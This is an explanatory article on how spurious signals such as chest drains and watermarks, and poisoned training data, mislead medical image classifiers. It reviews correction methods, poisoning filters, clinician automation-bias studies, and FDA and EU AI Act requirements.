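
$$\frac{2 \times 0.4}{2 \times 0.4 + 0.667 \times 0.6} = 67\%$$

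The sick patient now ranks higher. In the experiment, Kina and Petersen fitted a separate correction curve to each group's validation films, weighting them as if half the group's patients had the disease.

They conclude that the network had learned useful signs of the disease and that its final layer used them badly. This helps hospitals that build on a frozen pretrained model. But a correction curve of this kind normally only rises, so it doesn't change the order of patients within each group. The improvement from 0.226 to 0.73 comes entirely from comparisons between patients with drains and patients without. A radiologist who reads only films without drains would get the same ranking with higher probabilities, so more untreated pneumothoraces would cross a fixed threshold, along with more false alarms.

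The test set had 100 films, 25 for each combination of drain and disease. With 25 positive and 25 negative cases, an AUROC of 0.73 has a margin of error of roughly 0.14. Kina and Petersen report the variation over ten training runs, but that variation doesn't include the uncertainty from testing on so few patients.

The method also requires knowing, each time the classifier is used, whether the patient has a drain. If a record wrongly lists a drain for the second patient in the example, the formula lowers the probability from 40% to 18% instead of raising it to 67%. A separate drain detector could supply this information, but it would make mistakes too. Kina and Petersen trained one to label their films. It had an AUROC of 0.84 on 60 test images, and they kept only the films with its most confident predictions.

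They also propose a penalty that needs drain labels only during training. It penalises the network for giving different average probabilities to patients with and without a drain who have the same diagnosis. This worked better than the older training methods in their comparison, but not as well as recalibrating the ordinary network. Last-layer retraining scored 0.81 on aligned cases and 0.45 on misaligned ones.

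On a second collection, SIIM-ACR, the recalibrated ordinary classifier again did best. Results were less balanced for MedSigLIP, a frozen foundation model. After the correction, its score rose from 0.57 to 0.87 on misaligned cases but fell from 0.89 to 0.76 on aligned ones. The correction may have gone too far, although a difference of this size could be chance with so few films.

### When nobody has identified the signal

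Without group labels, a developer can try to guess the groups. The method Just Train Twice trains a network briefly, collects the training images the network gets wrong, and trains again with extra weight on those images. If the network has learned a shortcut, many of its mistakes should be images where the shortcut points to the wrong label. Other mistakes will be hard or wrongly labelled images, which also get extra weight.

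In UrbanCars, the outcome depended on when Li and colleagues stopped the first training run. After one pass through the data, the network's answers matched the background 83% of the time and the extra object 61% of the time. After two passes, both figures were about 71%. Stopping after one pass reduced the drop in accuracy from a misleading background from 15.3 points to 8.1, but increased the drop from a misleading object from 11.2 to 13.3. Stopping after two passes increased the background drop to 23.3 points and reduced the object drop to 5.3.

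#### Pruning what clean images do not use

Linhardt and colleagues consider a developer who has downloaded a pretrained model and has only a small set of images without the unknown signal. Attribution maps for these images look fine, because the signal never appears in them. BIFOLD's *Publication Highlight*, from the Berlin institute where the team works, explains the remedy as keeping the parts of the network that the clean images need and weakening the rest. The developer passes the clean images through the network, records the activity $a_i$ of each neuron, and multiplies its output from then on by

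$$c_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i^2]}{\mathbb{E}[a_i^2] + \lambda}$$

With $\lambda = 0.1$, a neuron with an average squared activity of 4 keeps 98% of its output. A neuron that responds mainly to watermarks might have an average of only 0.01 on clean images and would keep 9%. Since one neuron can respond to both horses and watermarks, an improved version applies the same rule to common patterns of activity across many neurons.

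The team tested this on skin images. Coloured patches appeared on 1.5% of the training images of ordinary moles, and the team pasted a patch onto every test image. The improved version was the only method that raised accuracy on the patched images by more than 10 percentage points, and it kept accuracy on clean images about the same. Retraining the whole network on clean images hardly helped with the patched ones. Pruning was also the most robust method in two of three tests in which a network had to distinguish watermarked cartons from similar objects. It gave no benefit for mountain bikes, where the spurious signal, a grey frame around the picture, already had little effect.

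Pruning cannot introduce new shortcuts, because it only reduces what the network responds to. However, it also removes useful responses that the clean images don't trigger. A small set of skin images may contain no examples of a rare cancer, and pruning could then weaken the features that detect it. Linhardt and colleagues suggest accepting a loss of 1 to 5% in accuracy on clean images, but a developer who doesn't know what the spurious signal is cannot measure how much pruning reduces the network's reliance on it. Pruning also fails if the supposedly clean images contain the signal. If a hospital included X-rays with chest drains, for example, pruning would preserve the features that detect drains.

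#### Generating counterexamples

Bender and colleagues look for the signal with an image generator, which changes a training picture just enough to change the classifier's answer. A teacher, who may be a person, then judges whether the change affected the thing the classifier should detect. If altering only the copyright tag changed the answer from "smiling" to "serious", the altered picture joins the training set with its original label. They then retrain the classifier and repeat the process.

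This raised average accuracy over the four groups from 51.3% to 79.6% in the copyright tag test, although the methods based on group labels had received perfect labels. It also reached 78.7% on the tissue slides. But in most of the tests, the teacher was another network, trained on data without the spurious link. A developer who had such a network could use it as the classifier instead. People acted as teachers only in a test with simple squares, where they also improved the classifier. Teachers who answered at random reduced its accuracy to chance.

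#### Asking a language model which features are spurious

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, used a language model to spot suspicious features. In November 2026 they reported an experiment on 1,152 CheXpert films. Half showed both a pneumothorax and a drain, and half showed neither, so the drain predicted the label perfectly. They trained a linear classifier on the features of a frozen, pretrained X-ray model.

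1. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features, and kept the 120 features that best distinguished films with a pneumothorax from the others.
2. The language model Claude Opus 5.5 described each feature and scored from 0 to 10 how far it marked something other than evidence of a pneumothorax. It gave 38 features a score of at least 8. They included drains, heart monitor leads, printed text and image borders.
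3. The researchers used these features to sort further films and find the directions $v$ in the pretrained model's features along which the suspicious signals varied.
4. They trained the classifier again with a penalty for relying on those directions. In the simplest version, for one direction and a classifier with weights $w$, the penalty is $\lambda (w \cdot v)^2$.

Worst-group accuracy was 33.3% with ordinary training and 56.0% with training on balanced data. Several versions of the penalty matched or exceeded the balanced result without using drain labels to find the directions.

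Balanced training is a weak baseline here, since guessing between two answers would score 50%. Each test group had only 25 patients, so one patient changes a group's accuracy by 4 points. The researchers also used drain labels to balance the further films and to choose the settings, using worst-group accuracy on labelled validation films. The language model identified plausible spurious signals without help, but a hospital with no drain labels could not repeat the whole procedure.

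### Does removing one shortcut strengthen another?

Li and colleagues compare repairing shortcuts to playing Whac-A-Mole, because fixing one makes another appear. They object that most remedies have been developed on datasets like Waterbirds, which has only one known spurious signal, while real images contain several. Their results on UrbanCars support this. The table shows how far a network's accuracy fell, in percentage points, from its level on the usual mix when each cue was misleading.

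| Training method | Background misleads | Object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO, labels for both cues | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Group DRO, background labels only | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO, object labels only | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 2.1 | 2.7 | 5.9 |

When group DRO had labels for only one cue, the loss in accuracy from the other cue more than doubled. Gradient starvation may explain this, because once the background stops helping, the object is the next easy cue, and it still matches the label 95% of the time. Even so, repairing one shortcut helped overall, as the loss in accuracy when both cues were misleading fell from about 69 points to about 56.

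The evidence from ImageNet is weaker. Training on pictures with altered textures reduced the network's dependence on texture but increased the watermark's effect on cartons from 30 points to 36. Altering backgrounds did the same. But a 6-point increase is only three of the 50 validation pictures of cartons. Over all 1,000 categories, the watermark lowered accuracy by 25.4 points before the texture training and 25.9 after it.

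Li and colleagues propose the Last Layer Ensemble. For each known type of shortcut, they alter copies of the training pictures, for example by changing the background or adding a watermark, and train a separate final layer on those copies. A small additional classifier estimates which type of alteration a new picture most resembles and weights the final layers accordingly. Separate layers help because the alterations can interfere with one another; for instance, changing a picture's texture can make a watermark stand out more.

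In UrbanCars, this kept all three losses below 6 points and lowered accuracy on the usual mix by less than 1 point. On ImageNet, it reduced the accuracy loss due to the watermark from 25.4 to 6.2 points and made the network less dependent on texture and background. A network still lost 61 points on pictures with altered textures, compared with 69 after ordinary training. The developer needs no labels for individual images but must know every type of shortcut and be able to alter it. Adding watermarks to photographs is easy, but adding a realistic drain to thousands of X-rays, or removing a real one, is much harder.

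### Cleaning poisoned data

After an attack, the developer usually wants to delete the altered images and train again. The methods in the previous section for finding backdoors can serve as filters, but a filter that removes the altered images may also remove many good ones.

Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, assume that an investigation has already confirmed a few images as poisoned and a few as clean. For the ten categories of CIFAR-10 they used 22 verified images, two clean ones per category and two poisoned ones. A network trained on a different collection converts every image to features, and the filter estimates the probability that image $i$ is poisoned as

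$$\hat{g}_i = \frac{\sum_j e^{\tau s_{ij}}\, g_j}{\sum_j e^{\tau s_{ij}}}$$

The sums run over the verified images. Here $s_{ij}$ is the similarity between images $i$ and $j$, $g_j$ is 1 if image $j$ is poisoned and 0 if it is clean, and $\tau$ controls how much the closest images count. The developer deletes every image whose result is at least 0.5.

Suppose $\tau$ is 10 and an image has a similarity of 0.9 to both poisoned examples and 0.6 to all 20 clean ones. Each poisoned example then counts about 20 times as much as a clean one, and the result is 0.67, so the image is removed. If its similarity to the poisoned examples were 0.7, the result would be 0.21 and the image would be kept. No model is trained on the verified images, so having only a few of them cannot cause overfitting.

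The table compares filters used against an attack that altered 500 of the 50,000 training images by up to 16 on the 255-point brightness scale to make the network misclassify one chosen picture. The researchers trained the networks from scratch and averaged the results over 20 attacks.

| Defence | Images removed | Poisoned images among them | Attack success | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 95% | 94.9% |
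| SAGE | 897 | 480 | 5% | 89.9% |
| Deep k-NN | 225 | 39 | 10% | 90.1% |
| Meta-Sift | 1,000 | 51 | 40% | 89.5% |
| EPIC | 20,174 | 60 | 5% | 87.9% |

SAGE found nearly all the poisoned images and removed fewer than 2% of the images in the dataset. EPIC stopped the attack just as often but discarded 40% of the dataset. Across all attacks of this type on CIFAR-10, SAGE lowered accuracy by 0.3 to 5.1 percentage points.

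The accuracy losses in the table are suspiciously similar. Deep k-NN removed fewer than 0.5% of the images, which should hardly affect accuracy, yet accuracy fell by almost 5 points. It also left more than 90% of the poison in place, yet attack success fell from 95% to 10%. The networks trained after filtering may have differed in other ways from those trained without a defence. If so, the figures overstate how much filtering reduces both accuracy and attack success.

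SAGE did less well against backdoors. It reduced the success rate of one attack from 91% to 13% and lowered accuracy by 2.4 points, but another attack still succeeded 46% of the time. The filter FLARE kept the success rates of all four backdoors to about 10% or less, but the networks trained on the remaining data were only 46 to 55% accurate.

The two confirmed poisoned images may be hard to obtain. Han and colleagues cite a study in which professional annotators missed over 86% of poisoned images whose labels were correct. An investigation after a known failure might find some, but by then the attack has worked. The filter also assumes that the poisoned images resemble one another, and an attacker could deliberately vary them. Han and colleagues did not test the filter on medical images, and they warn that features learned from ordinary photographs may not separate clean scans from poisoned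 ones.

A certified defence replaces detection with a proof that no attack below a certain size can do more than a stated amount of harm. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang calculated approximate limits of this kind in 2017 for developers who remove outliers before training. Deep partition aggregation, a later method by Levine and Feizi, gives a guarantee for each prediction. The developer splits the training images into separate parts by a fixed rule, trains a classifier on each part, and lets the classifiers vote. An image that an attacker adds goes into only one part, so it can change only one vote. If the winning category has $A$ votes and the runner-up $B$, then $m$ added images cannot change the result as long as

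$$A - B > 2m$$

With 250 classifiers and a vote of 120 to 80, for example, the prediction is safe against 19 added images, whatever they look like.

Obtaining this guarantee lowers accuracy because each classifier learns from only a fraction of the data. Suppose an attacker adds 47 films to the 4,708 chest X-rays in Tamang's backdoor experiment, or about 1%. The guarantee would then require a winning margin of at least 95 votes, so the developer would need at least 95 classifiers, each trained on about 50 films. With 95 classifiers, the guarantee would hold only for patients on whom all of them agreed.

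## From a wrong signal to a fatal error

A classifier's wrong answer harms a patient only if it changes what a doctor does, or when. The argument that a spurious signal can cost lives therefore has several steps:

1. The signal makes the classifier's errors concentrate in one kind of patient.
2. Ordinary validation hides those errors.
3. The clinician who uses the classifier does not catch them.
4. The condition that the classifier and the clinician both miss can kill.
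5. A spurious signal can therefore lead to a patient's death.

The conclusion is only that a classifier trained on a wrong signal can make a fatal error. Whether more of a hospital's patients would die with such a classifier than without one depends mostly on how clinicians use it.

### Where the errors fall and why a test score hides them

Suppose a test set contains 1,000 films with a pneumothorax, and 800 of them show a chest drain. One classifier relies on drains and finds 95% of the cases with a drain but only 50% of the others. A second classifier ignores drains and finds 86% of the cases in each group. These numbers are invented, except for the share of films with drains, which matches the 2019 audit of the NIH collection.

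| Films with a pneumothorax | Number | Found by the classifier that relies on drains | Found by the classifier that ignores them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drain visible | 800 | 760 | 688 |
| No drain visible | 200 | 100 | 172 |
| All | 1,000 | 860 | 860 |

Both classifiers have a sensitivity of 86%. The one that relies on drains misses 100 of the 200 untreated patients, while the other misses 28. Untreated patients account for a fifth of the films but 71% of the drain-reliant classifier's errors (100 of 140).

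An overall score can even rise when a classifier gets worse. If further training raised the drain-reliant classifier's sensitivity to 99% for patients with drains and lowered it to 40% for the rest, it would find 872 cases instead of 860. A developer who chose by overall sensitivity would pick the new version, which misses 120 untreated patients.

Developers can detect these errors in validation by scoring the untreated patients separately, but so far most seem not to. Testing at another hospital does not replace this check, because that hospital's X-rays show drains too.

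Errors concentrated in particular groups of patients are not always dangerous. A classifier that treats the marks of a portable scanner as evidence of pneumonia will tend to overestimate the risk in bedridden patients and underestimate it in those who can walk to the X-ray room. Patients who can walk are usually less ill, so a delay harms them less on average. A classifier that relies on chest drains to detect a collapsed lung is more dangerous because the patients it misses are those who haven't been treated.

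An attacker who plants a backdoor creates both conditions deliberately. The backdoor causes errors only on scans that contain the trigger, and no ordinary test set includes such scans.

### Whether clinicians catch the errors

Most medical classifiers advise a clinician who makes the final decision. Regulators have hoped that clinicians would notice a model's mistakes if they could see its reasoning. Sarah Jabbour, Michael Sjoding and their colleagues published the most direct test of this idea in JAMA in 2023, and the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes it.

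The team recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The participants read short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, together with their chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) were as causes. They worked on two cases without AI and six with it. Three of the six came with predictions from an ordinary model, and the other three with predictions from models designed to follow a spurious signal. One of these models predicted pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over, another predicted heart failure in patients with obesity, and a third predicted COPD if the X-ray was blurred.

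About half the participants also saw an attribution map for each prediction. Without AI, clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how the predictions changed that figure, in percentage points.

| Predictions shown | Without attribution maps | With attribution maps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The harm from biased predictions was far greater than the benefit from ordinary ones. The maps seemed to recover 2.3 points of the loss, but the margin of error ran from −2.7 to 7.2, so the true benefit could be zero. Jabbour told the university that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it conveys. A map that highlights an elderly patient's bones could show that the model is responding to age, but only to a reader who knows that models do this.

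These figures allow a rough estimate of when a flawed model does more harm than good. Suppose a model behaves like the ordinary one for most patients and like the biased one for the rest. Without maps, it lowers average accuracy once the second group exceeds about 20% of patients, because 2.9 / (2.9 + 11.3) is about 0.20. Below that share, the hospital's average accuracy rises, but patients in the second group get worse diagnoses than they would have without AI.

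The experiment provides only limited evidence about deaths. The participants answered an online survey, so they could not see the patients in person, order another test or come back an hour later. They were also general hospital clinicians, not radiologists. The biased models raised false alarms, whereas a classifier that relies on drains misses a disease that is present. A false alarm can still lead a doctor away from the true cause, but a missed finding may influence doctors differently.

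Specialists are also vulnerable. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves and made 12 of the 40 in the main test wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
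|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group of radiologists was wrong more often than right when the system's suggestion was wrong. They were choosing among several categories of suspicion, so many of these errors may have been less serious than overlooking a cancer. They had just seen ten cases with correct suggestions, which probably encouraged them to trust the system. A classifier that relies on drains would build trust in a similar way, since it is right about most of the pneumothoraces a radiologist sees.

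Research gives little reason to expect explanations to solve this problem. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rates only eight of the studies it reviews, or 15.7%, as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction and 88.5% when they also saw an attribution map, but the last gain was not statistically significant. In another, researchers randomly assigned 118 people without medical expertise to one of three kinds of explanation. Those who saw counterfactual images, which show how a scan would have to change for the AI to change its answer, reported better understanding and more trust than those who saw the other two kinds. More trust is useful when the model is right, but it may make people less likely to reject a wrong answer.

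A classifier's reliance on chest drains is particularly hard to detect with attribution maps. The tube often lies beside the collapsed lung, so a map that highlights the tube can seem to highlight the disease. When the classifier misses a collapsed lung in an untreated patient, the map may show nothing suspicious.

### Whether the missed condition can kill

A pneumothorax can become a tension pneumothorax, in which air builds up in the chest, compresses the heart and large veins, and can kill within minutes. Patients on a ventilator are at particular risk, because the machine keeps pushing air into the chest. If a patient already has a chest drain, the air has a way to escape.

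Two things limit how many deaths a missed film could cause. Doctors learn to recognise a tension pneumothorax from the patient's condition and treat it without waiting for an X-ray, so some of the most urgent cases never depend on a classifier. Many other cases heal on their own. In a 2020 trial in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Brown and colleagues assigned 162 patients with a moderate or large spontaneous pneumothorax to observation instead of immediate drainage, and only 25 later needed a procedure. But those patients knew their diagnosis, and doctors were monitoring them. A patient with an unnoticed pneumothorax may go home, board a plane or start mechanical ventilation.

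The danger also varies with the disease. A missed melanoma can spread for months before anyone looks again, whereas a patient with pneumonia will often return within days because the symptoms get worse. Many conditions that classifiers are trained to detect can be fatal if missed, but only a small fraction of missed cases would end in death.

### Does a second reader remove the danger?

The main objection to the argument is that hospitals seldom let a classifier decide alone. If a radiologist also reads every film, a classifier that misses half the untreated cases still detects the other half, and may flag some that the radiologist would have missed.

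The objection is correct if the absence of a flag does not affect how the radiologist reads a film. Suppose a radiologist working alone finds 90% of untreated pneumothoraces and would find 98% of those that the classifier flags. In the earlier example, the classifier flags 100 of the 200 untreated patients and misses the other 100. The outcome then depends on how carefully the radiologist reads the 100 unflagged films.

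| How the radiologist works | Untreated pneumothoraces missed, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Without the classifier | 20 |
| With it, finding 90% of the unflagged cases | 12 |
| With it, finding 82% of the unflagged cases | 20 |
| With it, finding 75% of the unflagged cases | 27 |

A badly flawed classifier can thus prevent misses if the radiologist stays alert, but it adds misses if the radiologist's sensitivity on unflagged films falls by more than 8 percentage points. In the JAMA experiment, biased advice lowered accuracy by about 11 points. The two figures measure different things, but they are close enough that a human reader may not make the classifier safe. The calculation may also make the classifier look safer than it is, because the films it misses could be harder for the radiologist too.

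If 2% of the missed patients died as a result (another invented figure), the expected number of deaths would be 0.40 without the classifier, 0.24 if an alert radiologist used it and 0.54 if the radiologist relied on it heavily. A spurious signal can contribute to a particular patient's death even in a hospital where the classifier saves lives overall. A family or a court may care about that patient, but a hospital deciding whether to buy the software also needs to consider the total number of deaths.

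The best evidence for a narrow role for AI comes from breast screening. In Sweden, the MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with AI. The AI marked suspicious areas and estimated each woman's risk. One radiologist then read the mammogram if the risk was low, and two read it if the risk was high. Kristina Lång's team reported in *The Lancet* in January 2026 that 1.55 women per 1,000 in the AI group had a cancer diagnosed between screening rounds, compared with 1.76 in the standard group. These include cancers that screening missed, so the AI did not increase dangerous misses overall and may have reduced them.

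That is strong evidence that supervised AI can work well, but the result is an average over 106,000 women, and the AI could still work badly for a small group of them. Mammography screening also has no close equivalent of the chest drain, since most of the women have had no treatment that would reveal the diagnosis.

Hospitals can restrict a classifier even further and use it only to decide which films a radiologist reads first. The radiologist still reads every film, but the classifier can delay a diagnosis. In the invented example, 760 of the 860 correct alarms, or 88%, are for patients who already have a drain. Their films move ahead of those of the 100 untreated patients whom the classifier missed. If ten flagged films move ahead of such a patient's film and each takes three minutes to read, the radiologist reaches that patient's film half an hour later. For most patients this makes no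 difference, but a tension pneumothorax can develop in that time.

### What harm anyone has documented

As of December 2026, there appears to be no public record of a patient's death being traced to a spurious signal or poisoned training data in a medical image classifier. The argument that either could cause a death rests on experiments that support its steps separately.

In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee and colleagues (2025) examined 950 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by November 2024. They found 182 recalls involving 60 of the devices. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and the most common reason was an error in diagnosis or measurement. This category of error includes many faults unrelated to training data, such as a program attaching a measurement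 to the wrong scan. A recall usually means that the company corrected the product, often with a software update, and does not imply that anyone was hurt.

Adverse event reports contain even less information about causes. Manufacturers must tell the FDA about deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused or contributed to, and hospitals must report deaths. Handley, Krevat and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*, read 429 reports about devices that use machine learning. They judged that 108 might involve the AI, while 148 did not contain enough information to tell.

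A death caused by a spurious signal would probably not be recognisable in this system. If a classifier and a radiologist both overlook a pneumothorax, the hospital is likely to record a reading error by the radiologist. Radiologists sometimes miss a pneumothorax without any AI, so one more miss gives nobody a reason to suspect the software. Even a hospital that did suspect the software could not identify the cause from one patient. An investigator would have to gather many missed cases and notice that the patients had no chest drains.

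The statistics would be simple if someone collected the right data. A classifier that finds 95% of pneumothoraces should miss about one in 20. If a hospital recorded 20 untreated cases and the classifier had missed ten, chance could not plausibly explain the difference. But the hospital would need a reliable diagnosis for every patient, a log of the classifier's outputs and a record of who had a drain. Reporting systems that rely on complaints about a device don't routinely collect any of these.

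Poisoning would be even harder to recognise. An investigator who found that a classifier kept missing one kind of patient would reasonably suspect poor curation first. To show that somebody had altered the training images, the investigator would need the original training images. The company that built the classifier holds those images, if it has kept them.

The absence of documented deaths is therefore weak evidence that there have been none. It does make it less likely that spurious signals kill many patients in obvious ways, and the good results from breast screening show that harm is not inevitable.

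### Requirements in the United States

The FDA reviews medical AI as a device, and its guidance for developers is still a draft. Morrison Foerster (2025) describes the document, which the agency released on 6 January 2025. It contains recommendations on what developers should include when they apply to sell an AI-enabled device, and on how they should design, deploy and maintain it. Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care* lists some of what developers should do under the guidance:

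- explain the design of the model openly
- validate its performance and safety across representative populations
- deal with bias early in development
- monitor performance after sale, to detect problems such as a gradual decline

The draft also mentions data poisoning among the security threats that developers should consider.

Testing across representative populations might not reveal the classifier's reliance on drains. A developer could divide patients by age, sex and race, find similar results in every group, and never compare treated with untreated patients. Monitoring after sale is more likely to reveal it if the hospital checks the classifier against confirmed diagnoses and records treatment. If the hospital tracks only how often the classifier raises an alarm, that rate could stay constant for years while the classifier kept missing the same kind of patient.

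The FDA has raised the guidance's priority. In fiscal 2026 it was on the B-list, which holds documents that the agency will publish if it has the resources. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the final version is among the top priorities for fiscal 2027, which ends on 30 September 2027. Even final FDA guidance is not binding, but companies have a strong incentive to follow it because the FDA decides on their applications.

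The FDA has no settled approach yet for generative models, including those that write a report directly from an X-ray. On 18 August, it issued a discussion paper on such devices and asked for comments on how to assess their risks, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards (FDA, 2026).

### Requirements in the European Union

The EU's AI Act will impose binding duties. It classifies an AI medical device as high-risk if an independent body must assess it before sale, as is the case for most diagnostic software. Articles 10 and 15 are the most relevant to spurious signals and poisoning.

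Article 10, as reproduced by activeMind.legal, requires developers to examine their data for biases that are likely to affect people's health and safety, and to take measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them. Developers must also identify gaps in the data. The training, validation and test sets must be relevant, "sufficiently representative", and as complete and free of errors as possible.

A collection of chest X-rays in which most pneumothorax films show a drain could meet some of these conditions and fail others. Every label might be correct, which would make the data free of errors in the ordinary sense. But even if the films accurately represented a hospital's archive, they would not represent the patients the classifier is supposed to help. The link between drains and disease is also a bias that affects health. Detecting the problem under Article 10 therefore depends on the developer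 and the assessor comparing the data with the device's intended use.

Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Its wording, on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, is unusually specific about attacks. Where appropriate, developers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to manipulation of the training data (data poisoning), manipulation of pretrained components (model poisoning), and adversarial examples. The inclusion of pretrained components matters for hospitals and companies that build on someone else's model, because their systems can inherit a backdoor without any change to their own data.

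Signals that get into the training data by accident fall under a different part of Article 15, which requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) concludes that the robustness and cybersecurity provisions both require resilience against disruptions of performance, and examines how hard they may be to apply given current research. Article 15 sets no minimum accuracy and no limit on how far accuracy may differ between groups. Developers must use the system's instructions to declare its accuracy and the metrics they used, but the article does not require them to include worst-group accuracy.

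Technical standards should supply such details, and a developer who follows an official standard is legally presumed to comply. But the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the 21 October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still working on the rest.

Partly because of this delay, lawmakers postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The amending regulation on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of legislation, sets these dates:

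| Systems | Date from which Articles 10 and 15 apply |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses that the Act lists in Annex III, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under Annex I, including medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

According to Taylor Wessing, the date for medical devices had been 2 August 2027. Until the new date, manufacturers have to comply only with the EU's existing medical device rules, which require clinical evidence but do not include the AI Act's provisions on training data.

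Many classifiers may be exempt from the new duties for longer. The Act will cover a high-risk system that was already on the market before 2 August 2028 only if its design changes significantly after that date. Developers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. Outside this exception, a hospital could keep using an old classifier that no one has ever examined under Article 10.

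Articles 10 and 15 may also stop applying directly to medical devices. LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025) reports that on 16 December 2025 the Commission proposed moving the devices from Section A of Annex I to Section B, where the two articles do not apply directly. The Commission has to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes more detailed rules for products in Section B. The 2026 amendment moved machinery to Section B but left medical devices in Section A. It also requires the Commission to publish guidelines by 1 August 2027 on how manufacturers can avoid duplicating work under both sets of rules.

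The proposal for medical devices is part of a wider reform that is not yet law. *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) reports that the TÜV-Verband, a German association of testing organisations, warned in September against taking medical devices out of the AI Act. The European Parliament's health committee had adopted its position on the reform by early December, according to Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten*, but the Parliament and the member states still have to agree on a final text.
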